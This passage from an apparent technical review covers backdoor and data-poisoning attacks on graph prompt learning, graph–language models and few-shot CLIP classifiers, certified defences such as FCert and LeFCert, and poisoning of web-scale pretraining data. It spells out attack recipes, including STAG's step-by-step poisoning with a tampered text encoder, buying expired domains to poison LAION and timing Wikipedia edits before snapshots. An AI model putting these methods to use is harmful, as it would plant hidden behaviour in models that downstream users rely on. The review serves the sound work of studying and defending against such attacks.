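| CiteSeer, none | 71.75% | – | – |
| CiteSeer, GTA | 56.32% | 65.36% | 4.62% |
| CiteSeer, UGBA | 54.90% | 66.88% | 4.63% |
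| CiteSeer, DTGBA | 71.56% | 95.30% | 49.85% |
| CiteSeer, DTGBA++ | 71.86% | 99.68% | 89.45% |

Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to clean a suspect prompt, although a user with ten clean nodes per class could tune a new one instead. With a single trigger node at test time, the attack still succeeded 84.43% of the time on Cora and 79.11% on CiteSeer. That node can be a paper already in the graph, so the attacker only has to add one citation and edit one text. A prompt tuned on Cora also worked on CiteSeer, where the model assigned 88.96% of triggered nodes to the target class.

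This attack depends more on the links in the graph than on the text. On Cora, changing the text improved the success rate by less than 2%. Some of the effect of these changes is evasion, because a classifier trained only on clean texts assigned up to 39% of the altered texts to the target class.

### Backdoors from pretraining

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents CrossBA, in which the attacker pretrains and releases an encoder without knowing how it will be used. The trigger is a set of three nodes, all linked to each other, that the attacker attaches to one node of the input graph. Pretraining alternates between adjusting the features of the trigger nodes and adjusting the encoder. It pulls the embedding of every triggered graph towards the embedding of the trigger alone and away from the embedding of the same graph without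 the trigger. It also keeps the embeddings of clean graphs close to those that an encoder without the backdoor would produce.

The attack causes a feature collision between all triggered inputs, so they tend to get the same label whatever classes a user later defines, even if the user tunes the prompt on clean examples. Across node and graph classification and three kinds of prompt learning, the attack's success rate was above 85%, and clean accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. Pruning links between dissimilar nodes still left the success rate above 70%.

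"Success" here means that triggered inputs reach whichever class lies near the trigger's embedding. The attacker doesn't choose that class. When Luo, Sun and colleagues tested CrossBA on the graph foundation model GCOPE, it sent every triggered Cora node to a single class, but its success rate was only 14.29% when the attacker had to reach a specified class. That is one in seven, the chance that the single class is the specified one.

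In the GFM-BA attack, the attacker collects embeddings from the pretraining graphs and picks several that lie far apart, hoping they will later fall into different classes. A generator then takes a node's features and one of the chosen embeddings, and produces three trigger nodes that move the node's embedding to the chosen one. Once the user's classifier is running, the attacker tries a few triggers, sees which class each one produces and keeps the useful one.

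GFM-BA produced the specified class in 78.5% to 100% of cases on three graph foundation models, each adapted with five labelled nodes per class. In tests that counted any fixed class as a success, it succeeded at least 96% of the time after the user fine-tuned the encoder. To prepare for fine-tuning, the attacker varies the encoder's most changeable weights while training the generator, so that the triggers don't depend on them.

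Luo, Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker controls pretraining, but GFM-BA never alters the encoder. They describe the attack as activating a backdoor already latent in the encoder. Since the attacker plants nothing, "evasion" would be a more accurate term. Leaving the encoder unaltered also makes the attack easier to carry out, because someone with a public encoder and suitable graphs could build the generator without releasing a model. Downloading the encoder from a trusted source would therefore not protect against the attack.

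Neither team tested models that join graphs and text. Lyu and colleagues explicitly leave text-attributed graphs to future work.

### Attacking only the graph or only the text

*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao et al., 2026) adapted two existing backdoor attacks to models that join graphs and text. CrossBA works on the graph side, and PoisonPrompt, designed for the prompts of large language models, works on the text side. The target models were GraphCLIP, the similar G2P2, and GraphGPT, which feeds graph embeddings into a large language model. In the table, each cell for an attack gives the success rate, then clean accuracy.

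| Graph and model | Accuracy without attack | CrossBA | PoisonPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphGPT | 92.5% | 35.6 / 73.2% | 12.3 / 25.5% |
| Cora, GraphCLIP | 67.3% | 32.2 / 13.8% | 13.4 / 49.3% |
| Cora, G2P2 | 62.5% | 33.2 / 16.9% | 16.5 / 54.6% |
| OGB-arxiv, GraphGPT | 42.8% | 25.8 / 11.3% | 1.7 / 5.7% |
| OGB-arxiv, GraphCLIP | 31.2% | 37.3 / 18.5% | 31.4 / 21.6% |
| OGB-arxiv, G2P2 | 22.3% | 42.7 / 8.7% | 3.6 / 20.7% |

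CrossBA succeeded 25.8% to 42.7% of the time and PoisonPrompt 1.7% to 31.4%, and clean accuracy often collapsed. For example, GraphCLIP's clean accuracy on Cora was 13.8%, no better than guessing at random among the dataset's seven subjects.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to alignment, the training that brings the embedding of a node's subgraph close to the embedding of its text. Suppose a poisoned node's text has the embedding (1, 0) and the target class lies at (0, 1). If the attacker only adds a trigger to the graph, alignment still pulls the node's graph embedding toward (1, 0), so the encoder learns to ignore the trigger. If the attacker changes only the text, the graph contains no trigger for the encoder to learn, and the model predicts from the graph embedding. If the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the text so that its embedding is (0, 1), ordinary alignment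 trains the encoder to place triggered nodes in the target class.

Lin and colleagues counted how often GraphCLIP placed a node from the Cora dataset closer to the attacker's target class than to its true class. This happened for 6% of nodes with no attack, 6% with a trigger only in the graph, 5% with a trigger only in the text, and 97% with triggers in both.

The explanation is convincing for those tests, but one-sided attacks don't always fail. In the full results, CrossBA succeeded on 61.4% of triggered CiteSeer nodes and 76.6% of triggered WikiCS nodes with GraphCLIP, without lowering clean accuracy on either dataset. A pull back towards the clean text also doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed on Cora, where the adapted attacks may have disrupted training.

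Xue and colleagues found that UGBA, whose trigger is purely structural, succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on G2P2. However, their attacker tunes G2P2's prompt, which is a set of vectors in front of the class name. Tuning can move the text embeddings of the classes towards the triggered graphs, so the attacker in effect controls both the graph side and the text side.

### How STAG poisons both sides

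In STAG, an attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker poisons a public graph and supplies a text encoder. The attacker can add nodes and phrases to the graph but doesn't know the victim's graph encoder, its training gradients or how it makes predictions. The supplied text encoder is a genuine frozen model with a soft prompt of 20 learned vectors placed before every input.

The attacker can't change labels because, according to Lin and colleagues, the victim assigns them. This does little to limit the attacker, since the alignment loss contains no labels. However, the attacker must know which nodes belong to the target class, because the attack uses their average text embedding, c_t, as its target.

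1. The attacker trains a surrogate graph encoder on clean pairs of subgraphs and texts.
2. A small generator network takes a node's text embedding and designs a trigger, by default eight nodes with features and links.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate to place clean nodes near their own texts and triggered nodes near c_t, and adjusts the generator to bring the triggered nodes closer still.
4. Two further terms disguise the trigger. One keeps its features near c_t even if they shift slightly, because real text will not match them exactly. The other keeps the mean and variance of the number of links per node close to their original values.
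5. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes five descriptions that keep keywords from the node's text but sound like the target class. The attacker chooses the one whose embedding is closest to the trigger's features.
6. The attacker trains the soft prompt so that any text containing a fixed phrase gets an embedding near the triggered graphs, while other texts stay near their own graphs.
7. The victim trains on the poisoned graph with the supplied text encoder. At test time, the attacker adds the phrase and the trigger nodes to a node that the victim should misclassify.

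In steps 3 and 6, similarity means

sim(a, b) = cos(a, b) − ‖a − b‖

Cosine similarity ignores length, so two embeddings could point in the same direction and still end up apart after passing through the victim's unknown prediction layer. Subtracting the distance between them guards against this.

### STAG's results and its budget

Each cell gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy, with the accuracy of an unattacked model in brackets.

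| Graph | GraphCLIP | GraphGPT | G2P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 93.2 / 68.3% (67.3%) | 97.7 / 94.6% (92.5%) | 100.0 / 59.6% (62.5%) |
| CiteSeer | 92.4 / 63.7% (65.2%) | 95.4 / 83.6% (83.1%) | 100.0 / 61.9% (65.3%) |
| WikiCS | 100.0 / 57.4% (58.5%) | 100.0 / 67.6% (67.7%) | 100.0 / 64.5% (64.6%) |
| OGB-arxiv | 98.6 / 28.9% (31.2%) | 93.6 / 43.3% (42.8%) | 100.0 / 18.9% (22.3%) |

STAG's success rate averaged 97.6%, compared with 42.1% for CrossBA, 10.8% for PoisonPrompt and 13.4% for Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, which Lin and colleagues adapted from images. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points.

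Three defences had almost no effect on STAG. Prune removed links between nodes with a cosine similarity below 0.4, an outlier detector removed the 3% most unusual nodes, and DOMINANT removed the 3% most unusual links. STAG's average success rate across the three models stayed at or above 95.2% on Cora and 96.6% on OGB-arxiv. DOMINANT did lower CrossBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv, from 35.3% to 12.1%.

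The trigger also looked normal by the usual measures. On Cora, the trigger text had a perplexity of 58.4, close to the 53.4 of clean text, while PoisonPrompt's exceeded 67,000. The trigger changed the average number of links per node in a subgraph by 0.66, compared with 4.39 for CrossBA.

But the attacker adds a huge number of nodes. In the standard setting, 60% of the graph is training data, the attacker poisons 40% of it, and each poisoned node gets eight trigger nodes. If the 40% refers to the training nodes, as the definition of the poisoned set suggests, the attacker adds

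0.6 × 0.4 × 8 = 1.92

nodes for every genuine one. On Cora that means about 5,200 fake papers beside 2,708 real ones. A detector that removes 3% of the nodes can't do much about fakes that make up two thirds of the graph. The eight nodes of each trigger also carry identical text, so a search for duplicates should find them. Lin and colleagues report that success was already high when they poisoned 10% of the nodes, but even this would add about 1,300 papers to Cora.

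The supplied text encoder may be the easier part to defend against, because a user who downloads the original encoder from its publisher doesn't get the attacker's soft prompt. When Lin and colleagues removed the text-side objective, STAG's success rate dropped substantially, although removing the graph-side objective lowered it more.

### How much of this concerns a few labelled nodes

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Labelled data for the victim's task | Tested on a graph–language model |
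|---|---|---|---|
| TAGBD | text and labels of some training nodes | 10% of nodes, plus the poison | no |
| Krait | training nodes, their labels and part of prompt tuning | all training nodes | no |
| DTGBA | all of prompt tuning | 5 or 10 per class in the main tests | yes |
| CrossBA | pretraining of the encoder | a few clean examples | only in Lin and colleagues' adaptation |
| GFM-BA | trigger nodes at test time, designed for a known encoder | 5 clean examples per class | no |
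| STAG | public training graph and text encoder | 60% of nodes for training | yes |

None of these experiments tests an attacker who only alters a few labelled nodes before the user adapts a clean graph–language model. The strong results on GraphCLIP and G2P2 all come from attackers who supply a component, either a prompt or a text encoder. TAGBD relies on poisoned training data alone, but its victim models were ordinary graph networks trained with far more labelled nodes than a few-shot user has.

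GFM-BA suggests how a support-set attack might work. Its generator designs neighbours that give a node almost any embedding the attacker chooses, which makes feature collisions possible. An attacker could attach such neighbours to a labelled support node instead of a test node. The node's own text and label would stay correct, but a prototype classifier would average the wrong embedding into the class. On a text-attributed graph, the attacker would also have to write readable text that gives the new neighbours the right features. Five candidate descriptions from a language model may not be enough when the target is one exact point.

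## What can be proved when only some examples are poisoned

Tests against known attacks can reveal a classifier's vulnerabilities but can't prove that it is safe. A certificate is a proof that rules out every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. For a few-shot classifier, the budget is the number of support examples, T, that an attacker may alter, and a certificate for one test input guarantees that no such alteration can change the prediction for that input.

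### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues' FCert was the first method to provide such certificates for few-shot classification. The largest T for which the guarantee holds is the "certified poisoning size" of the test input. It varies between photographs because a typical image of a heron is harder to get misclassified as an egret than a blurred image is. Certified accuracy at T is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certified poisoning size is at least T. No attack with that budget can push accuracy below this figure. Testing a real attack, such as adversarial support poisoning, gives an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, since a better attack might lower accuracy further.

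The attacker in these proofs is the strong one described earlier, who knows everything and may change inputs and labels at will. The proofs compare a clean support set with a poisoned one, and the birdwatcher doesn't know which she has. She can still compute the certificate on her own pictures, because the number of pictures that differ between the two sets is the same whichever set she starts from. If the certificate covers T alterations and no more than T of her pictures are poisoned, her classifier gives the same answer that the clean pictures would have given. That answer may still be wrong, because even a classifier built from clean pictures makes mistakes. She also has to guess how many pictures an attacker could have poisoned.

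### Certificates from voting

The older certificates rely on majority votes. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced, the user splits the training set into k groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the k classifiers vote. Adding or deleting one example affects only one group and so at most one vote. Apart from ties, the result is therefore safe against

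(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

additions or deletions, rounded down. The method works with any classifier, provided that training always gives the same result on the same data. The proof can never cover more than k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee requires many groups, and each classifier then learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, 50 groups of about 1,000 images gave 70.16% clean accuracy, and half of the test images were certified against nine additions or deletions. With 250 groups, clean accuracy fell to 55.65% and the guarantee to five.

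Good features make small groups much more practical. In another experiment, Levine and Feizi let the attacker change only labels, so all the classifiers could safely share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 groups of about 50 images, clean accuracy was still 89.02%, and half of the test images were certified against 392 wrong labels.

A support set of 25 pictures is still very small. The birdwatcher can split it into five groups, each with one picture of every species, and classify her heron photograph by the most similar picture in each group. With the similarities from the earlier example, all five groups vote for heron. Two altered pictures can change two votes, which leaves heron ahead by three to two, so the certificate covers T = 2. This assumes that she assigns pictures to groups by their place in her list. Levine and Feizi assign them by content, so an altered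 picture can move to another group and change two votes. But each classifier uses only one picture per species, and if one of the five were wrong without any poisoning, the guarantee would fall to one altered picture.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers already predict by vote. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved that altering one example changes at most one of the k nearest neighbours' votes, so no extra training is necessary. In their experiments, which used k = 5,000, replacing hand-designed image features with CLIP's embeddings improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 500 altered images by 43.0%. A few-shot user with only five pictures of each species can't have 5,000 neighbours, and has little reason to count more than five votes.

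Both methods also do badly if the attacker can alter some pictures of every species. One altered picture per species lets the attacker put a poisoned picture in each of the five groups and corrupt every vote. With two per species, the attacker can place eight pictures of the other four species right next to the heron photograph, filling the five nearest places.

### How FCert limits the damage

Voting loses information because a vote for heron counts the same whether heron won narrowly or easily. FCert instead uses the distances themselves, and for each class it proceeds as follows.

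1. It measures the distance from the test input's embedding to each of the K support embeddings, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest, d_1 to d_K.
2. It drops the K′ smallest and the K′ largest.
3. It averages the K − 2K′ distances that remain.

The class with the lowest average is the prediction.

Suppose a class has examples at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the test input, and K′ is 1. FCert drops 1 and 5, so the score is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. An attacker who controls one example can raise the score most by moving the nearest one beyond 5. FCert then drops that example and the one at 2, and the score becomes (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. Moving the example further has no effect, because FCert drops it anyway. Moving a different example raises the score less. For instance, moving the one at 3 gives (2 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3.67. The attacker can lower the score most by moving the example at 5 right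 next to the test input, which gives (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. One altered example can therefore move the score only between 2 and 4. An ordinary average has no such limit, since moving one example from 1 to 1,000 would raise it from 3 to 202.8.

In general, T altered examples shift the window of distances that FCert averages by T places:

highest score = average of d_(K′+1+T) to d_(K−K′+T)

lowest score = average of d_(K′+1−T) to d_(K−K′−T)

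The prediction is certain if the highest possible score of the predicted class is below the lowest possible score of every other class. These bounds take almost no time to compute. With CLIP, FCert needed roughly 8 milliseconds per test input, about as long as plain prototypes. Bagging, a voting method that here used 1,000 classifiers, needed nearly 300 milliseconds.

FCert gives the birdwatcher a much better guarantee than plain prototypes, with which one altered egret picture was enough to change the answer. Taking distance as 1 minus similarity, the heron pictures lie between 0.18 and 0.22 from her heron photograph, and the egret pictures between 0.23 and 0.27. With K′ = 2, only the middle distance of each species counts, which is 0.20 for herons and 0.25 for egrets. Altering two heron pictures can raise the heron distance to 0.22 at most, and altering two egret pictures can lower the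 egret distance to 0.23 at most. If the other three species are further away than the egrets, an attacker who alters up to two pictures of every species cannot change the answer.

### A total budget or a budget per class

Wang and colleagues study two budgets, T poisoned examples in total and T per class. The birdwatcher's photograph is safe under both, but the two often give different results. Suppose class A has distances 1 to 5, class B has distances 4 to 8, and K′ is 2, so each class's score is its middle distance. The clean scores are 3 for A and 6 for B, and the prediction is A.

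| Altered in A | Altered in B | Highest score of A | Lowest score of B | Prediction certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | no |

The first three rows cover all the ways to divide a total budget of two, so the prediction is safe against any two altered examples. The last row shows that it isn't safe against two per class. With a total budget, the attacker has no reason to alter examples in any class except the predicted one and one rival, so the proof only has to check each split of the budget between those two.

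Wang and colleagues also prove that their certificates are tight, meaning that an attacker who alters one more example than the certificate covers can always either change the prediction or produce a tie. The attack needs no optimisation, because it can replace some pictures with copies of the class's most distant picture, or of its nearest one. A person might notice the duplicates, but an attacker could presumably get the same distances with different pictures. Tightness applies only to FCert's own rule, so another classifier might tolerate more poison on the same support set.

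### The limit of half a class

FCert must keep at least one distance per class, so K′ can't exceed (K − 1)/2, rounded down, and T can't exceed K′. It can therefore certify at most two altered images with five per class, four with ten, and seven with 15 or 16. With one or two images per class, it can't certify any. If the attacker controls more images in a class than FCert drops, some poison stays in the average. In a test on bird photographs with 15 classes, 15 images per class and K′ = 5, a per-class attack lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 94.0% with four altered images per class. Accuracy fell to 53.6% with six and to zero with eight.

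Half a class may be a limit for other defences as well. Intuitively, if most of the pictures labelled "egret" are really herons, a classifier that learns only from the pictures cannot detect that the majority is wrong. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for a task, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a set of N. The paper proves this for several simplified tasks, including one that represents a perfect encoder, which groups all members of a class together and leaves the learner only to find out which label belongs to which cluster. The number of examples needed is then proportional to the number of classes, C. Since a support set has C × K examples, the tolerable number of poisoned ones is proportional to K. The theory doesn't give the factor of one half,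 but it suggests that the birdwatcher can tolerate more poisoned pictures by adding pictures of each species, but not by adding species.

The proof applies only to learners whose predictions would swap two labels if those labels were swapped throughout the training set. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't behave this way, because it gets the meaning of "egret" from the text encoder. A classifier that uses the class names could in principle do better than the limit allows.

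### Adding the class names

LeFCert, the method of Lai and colleagues, adds the class names to FCert. For each class c it sorts two lists of K distances. The first, p_1 to p_K, contains the distances from the test input to the support examples. The second, q_1 to q_K, contains the distances from the support examples to the embedding of the class sentence, t_c. LeFCert drops the M smallest and M largest entries of each list, where M plays the part of K′, and computes

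R_c = (sum of the remaining p_i) + λ · (average of the remaining q_i) · d(f, t_c)

where f is the test input's embedding, d is cosine distance and λ sets the weight of the text. The lowest R_c wins. An attacker can alter both lists but not d(f, t_c), which depends only on the test input and the class sentence. All the terms are non-negative, so the worst case again shifts each window by T places. (The main text of the paper says that the lists are in descending order, but the printed bounds are correct only for ascending order, which one of the proofs in the appendix uses.)

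Lai and colleagues intend the text to have more weight when the support images lie close to their class sentence. Their first formula does this by using similarities. The final formula uses distances instead, so images close to the sentence lower the average of the q_i and reduce the text's weight. The guarantee is still valid, but the stated reason for the weighting does not fit the final formula.

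The text has a large influence in the image experiments, where λ is 25. The birdwatcher's photograph has similarities of 0.28 and 0.24 to the heron and egret sentences, so the distances are 0.72 and 0.76. If the support pictures of both species lie 0.72 from their own sentences, the text terms are 25 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 12.96 for heron and 25 × 0.72 × 0.76 = 13.68 for egret. The text terms differ by 0.72, while the image terms differ by only 0.05. The pictures therefore have little effect here, except that an attacker can use them to change the weight of the text.

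### What the tests found

Lai and colleagues tested the methods on tasks with five classes and ten examples per class. CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet contain mostly everyday objects and animals, while CUB contains bird species. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy when the attacker may alter three support examples in total.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | DPA | FCert | LeFCert |
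|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 80 / 48% | 88 / 60% | 88 / 72% | 98 / 96% |
| tieredImageNet | 82 / 56% | 88 / 66% | 92 / 70% | 98 / 92% |
| CUB | 86 / 46% | 94 / 66% | 96 / 66% | 96 / 84% |
| Cora | 74 / 20% | 75 / 26% | 71 / 31% | 79 / 45% |
| CiteSeer | 59 / 9% | 65 / 16% | 53 / 19% | 65 / 49% |

LeFCert has the best certified accuracy in every row. FCert's lead over DPA is smaller than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where FCert beat every voting method. On CUB, DPA leads FCert by 92% to 88% at T = 1, and the two are tied at T = 3. At T = 5, which is half of a class's examples, every method in the table falls to zero on all five datasets.

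The image results come from only ten tasks with five test images each, so each image counts for two percentage points. FCert's 88% on CIFAR-FS means 44 correct answers out of 50, and with so few images its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. A second experiment used 100 test images per class but only one support set. It found a similar difference on CIFAR-FS, with clean accuracy of 99% for LeFCert and 85% for FCert, but on Cora LeFCert's advantage in clean accuracy almost disappeared, at 72% against 71%. Wang and colleagues used 20 tasks, or 100 test images for five classes.

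The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, zero-shot CLIP. It has no support examples to poison, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for any T. It would beat every method in the table at T = 5, and it may also do well at T = 3, because choosing between five familiar class names is fairly easy for CLIP. LeFCert would be most useful for tasks where the class names help but aren't sufficient, such as classifying satellite images or tissue samples, but the experiments include no such images.

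### Guarantees against small changes

LeFCert lets the attacker replace a picture with anything at all. A variant called LeFCert-L assumes that the attacker must also keep each change small, with an l2 length of at most 0.1. The difficulty is that a tiny change to a picture can cause a large change in its embedding, as feature collisions show. LeFCert-L therefore smooths the encoder. It adds random noise to a picture 1,000 times, encodes each noisy copy and averages the embeddings. Pautov and colleagues had proved that such an average can't change quickly:

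movement of the average embedding ≤ √(2/π) / σ × l2 length of the change

where σ is the strength of the noise. With σ = 1.0 and a change of 0.1, the embedding moves by at most 0.08. To find the worst case, LeFCert-L tries every choice of T pictures in a class and moves their distances by 0.08. For five pictures out of ten, that makes 252 combinations.

Because even poisoned pictures stay close to their original positions, the guarantee can hold when more than half of a class's examples are poisoned. But noise this strong hides much of each picture, which makes the classifier less accurate. Another version, LeFCert-LD, first removes most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images step by step. The table shows certified accuracy by the number of altered examples.

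| Dataset and method | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-L | 76% | 44% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-LD | 68% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| tieredImageNet, LeFCert | 98% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet, LeFCert-L | 84% | 42% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| tieredImageNet, LeFCert-LD | 96% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 28% |
| CUB, LeFCert | 96% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
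| CUB, LeFCert-L | 80% | 48% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| CUB, LeFCert-LD | 90% | 70% | 54% | 28% | 22% |

For up to three altered examples, the basic method is better because it certifies more test images against a stronger attacker. The variants help only a user who expects an attacker to alter at least half of a class while keeping every change tiny. That combination is unlikely, and the limit on each change is far stricter than the 8/255 per pixel value that several of the attacks allow. The good results on tieredImageNet may also be partly due to the diffusion model, which had been trained on ImageNet, the source of the tieredImageNet images. A user with unusual images may not find a suitable diffusion model.

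These guarantees are also less certain than the basic ones, because averaging 1,000 noisy copies only estimates the true average. The paper's formula gives an allowance for sampling error of 0.086 per distance at 95% confidence, slightly more than the 0.08 that the attacker can achieve. The formula is for an average of numbers, whereas LeFCert-L measures the distance between two averaged embeddings, so a rigorous proof would probably need a somewhat larger allowance.

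LeFCert-LD is slow, too. Ten tasks from tieredImageNet took just over an hour, compared with 51 seconds for LeFCert-L and 5.5 seconds for LeFCert.

### One poisoned set, many test photographs

An attacker must use the same poisoned support set against every photograph the birdwatcher classifies, but certifying each photograph separately does not account for this. Suppose an attacker with T = 2 can make the classifier get a heron photograph wrong only by altering two heron pictures, and a stork photograph wrong only by altering two stork pictures. Neither photograph has a certificate for T = 2, but no attack can make the classifier get both wrong, so a joint certificate can guarantee at least one correct answer.

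Jia and colleagues had used this idea for a classifier that counts all neighbours within a fixed distance. Lai and colleagues apply it to LeFCert and call the result LeFCert-C, which goes through every way of dividing T altered examples among the classes, counts how many test inputs would lose their guarantee under each division, and reports the worst case. With five classes, there are only 126 ways to divide up to four examples. The table gives certified accuracy at T = 4 from the experiment with one support set.

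| Dataset | FCert | LeFCert | LeFCert-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 37% | 90% | 94% |
| tieredImageNet | 49% | 71% | 85% |
| Cora | 17% | 24% | 41% |
| CiteSeer | 7% | 15% | 31% |

The gain is largest where individual guarantees are weak, and LeFCert-C took only five to seven seconds on each dataset. The true worst case is probably even milder than LeFCert-C assumes, because the method fixes how many examples the attacker alters in each class but lets the attacker alter different ones, in different ways, for each test input.

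Joint and individual guarantees are useful for different purposes. A joint guarantee that at least 85% of her photographs are classified correctly is enough for the birdwatcher to estimate how common herons are on a lake. But it doesn't help if she wants to report a rare species based on one photograph, because that photograph could be among the other 15%.

### Where the guarantees stop

All of these certificates assume that the encoder has not been tampered with. A poisoned encoder can place a test photograph in the wrong part of the embedding space, and the classifier's prediction may then be wrong even though it is certified as stable. LeFCert also relies on the text encoder and the class sentences. The attack on graph–language models that supplies a text encoder with a malicious prompt would undermine LeFCert's certificate without altering any support examples.

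LeFCert treats the embedding of the test input as fixed, which is reasonable for a photograph on the birdwatcher's own camera. But in a citation graph, rewriting an abstract or adding a citation can change the embeddings of both a test paper and nearby support examples. The certificates for Cora and CiteSeer don't cover such edits.

The guarantees also apply only to particular classifiers, not to an ordinary linear probe, Tip-Adapter, LP++ or a CoOp prompt, even one trained on the same pictures. DPA can give prompt learning some protection, since it works with any classifier whose training is repeatable. With five pictures per class, a user could train five prompts, each on one picture per class, and combine their predictions by vote. However, prompts trained on so little data would have poor accuracy.

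This kind of voting works with larger models and datasets. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies it to language models and provides guarantees for an agent's choice of tools when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the training data. In tests, the same defence reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead leaves the training method unchanged and bounds the parameters that ordinary gradient-based training could produce if an attacker can alter a limited number of examples. In principle this covers linear probes and CoOp. For CoOp, though, the calculation would have to pass through the text encoder at every training step, and such bounds tend to loosen with each step, so it isn't clear that they would certify anything useful.

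Even with the right classifier, a certificate only helps if the attacker stays within the budget, so it doesn't cover attacks like FLBA that alter the whole support set. The reviewers who accepted the FCert paper also questioned whether poisoning of few-shot support sets is a widespread or realistic threat. If they are right, certificates address a rare problem, although a user has little to lose by adopting FCert.

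### Triggers added at test time

Wang and colleagues leave backdoor attacks to future work, because a backdoor attacker alters the test input as well as the training data. Their certificates still cover part of the attack, because the birdwatcher can compute one for any photograph she receives, including one with a trigger in the corner. The certificate guarantees that her classifier gives that photograph the same answer as a classifier built on clean pictures would.

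A certificate can't guarantee that the clean classifier would label a photograph containing the trigger correctly. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) states that voting methods protect against backdoors if the trigger doesn't fool a classifier trained without poisoned data. Jia and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbour certificates with a plain white square as the trigger. Certified accuracy was about the same with and without the square, because the square alone didn't change a clean classifier's answers.

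An optimised trigger like FLBA's, however, could make the model classify a patched heron as an egret even if no examples were poisoned. FCert might then certify the answer "egret". To rule this out, the user would also need a guarantee against changes to the test input, and Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with existing certified defences against evasion. Those defences usually assume that the change is small in some norm, which a visible patch is not.

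FCert should be more effective against simple backdoors such as BadNets, whose patch has little effect on a classifier that hasn't been trained to respond to it, though nobody seems to have tested this. With 32 images per class, as in the BioMedCLIP tests, FCert can drop the 15 smallest and 15 largest distances, so one or two patched images with the wrong label would have little influence on its scores.

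## How poisoning a small labelled set differs from poisoning pretraining data

The certificates in the previous section hold only if nobody has tampered with the encoder. An attacker who can't reach the birdwatcher's 25 pictures could tamper with the encoder by planting image–text pairs in the data a developer uses to train the next CLIP. This attacker has to poison a dataset millions of times as large as hers without knowing what she will want to classify, and the poison's effect has to survive any later training.

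| | Pretraining data | Support set |
|---|---|---|
| Access | web pages that a developer will download | the few examples that one user picks |
| Poisons in typical tests | a few to about 1,000 | 1 to 25 |
| Share of the data | usually below 0.1% | at least 4% of a set of 25 |
| Knowledge of the victim | not necessary | usually the encoder, often the test photograph |
| Inspection | automatic filters | a person can look at every example |
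| Reach | everyone who uses the model for a task that involves the target | one classifier |
| Later training | may remove the poison's effect | usually none |

### Getting poison into a web-sized dataset

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to poison models trained like CLIP. For a targeted attack, they chose a photograph and a wrong class, such as "basketball", and added copies of the photograph to the training data, each with a different caption about basketballs. The attacker wants training to move the photograph's embedding towards the captions' embeddings, but training can also fit a false pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. Using many captions with one photograph makes it easier to move the photograph's embedding.

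With three such pairs among 3 million, the classifier assigned the photograph to the attacker's class, one of 1,000, in 40% of cases. A backdoor needed more poisoned data, succeeding about half of the time with a small patch on 300 images (0.01% of the data).

These experiments assumed that the poison would end up in the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could make sure of it. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of 400 million web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from those addresses. Domains expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls which images appear there. In 2023, an attacker could gain control of at least 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

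The buyer can't edit the captions, so they have to use addresses whose captions already mention the intended class. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of the dataset. When they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, the attack on a chosen photograph succeeded 60% of the time. They trained only one model and tried ten classes, so the true rate could be quite different.

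The same paper describes an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles twice a month. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the malicious edit remains in the published copy.

The more recent *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of the captions. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and posts images with misleading text. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had too few suitable ones for an attack that uses 30. ToxicTextCLIP therefore picks captions whose background details suit the intended class and uses a text generator to write variations on them. With 35 captions for each of 24 target photographs, mixed into a million pairs, the attack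 succeeded on 23 targets (95.83%), while an older method succeeded on 15.

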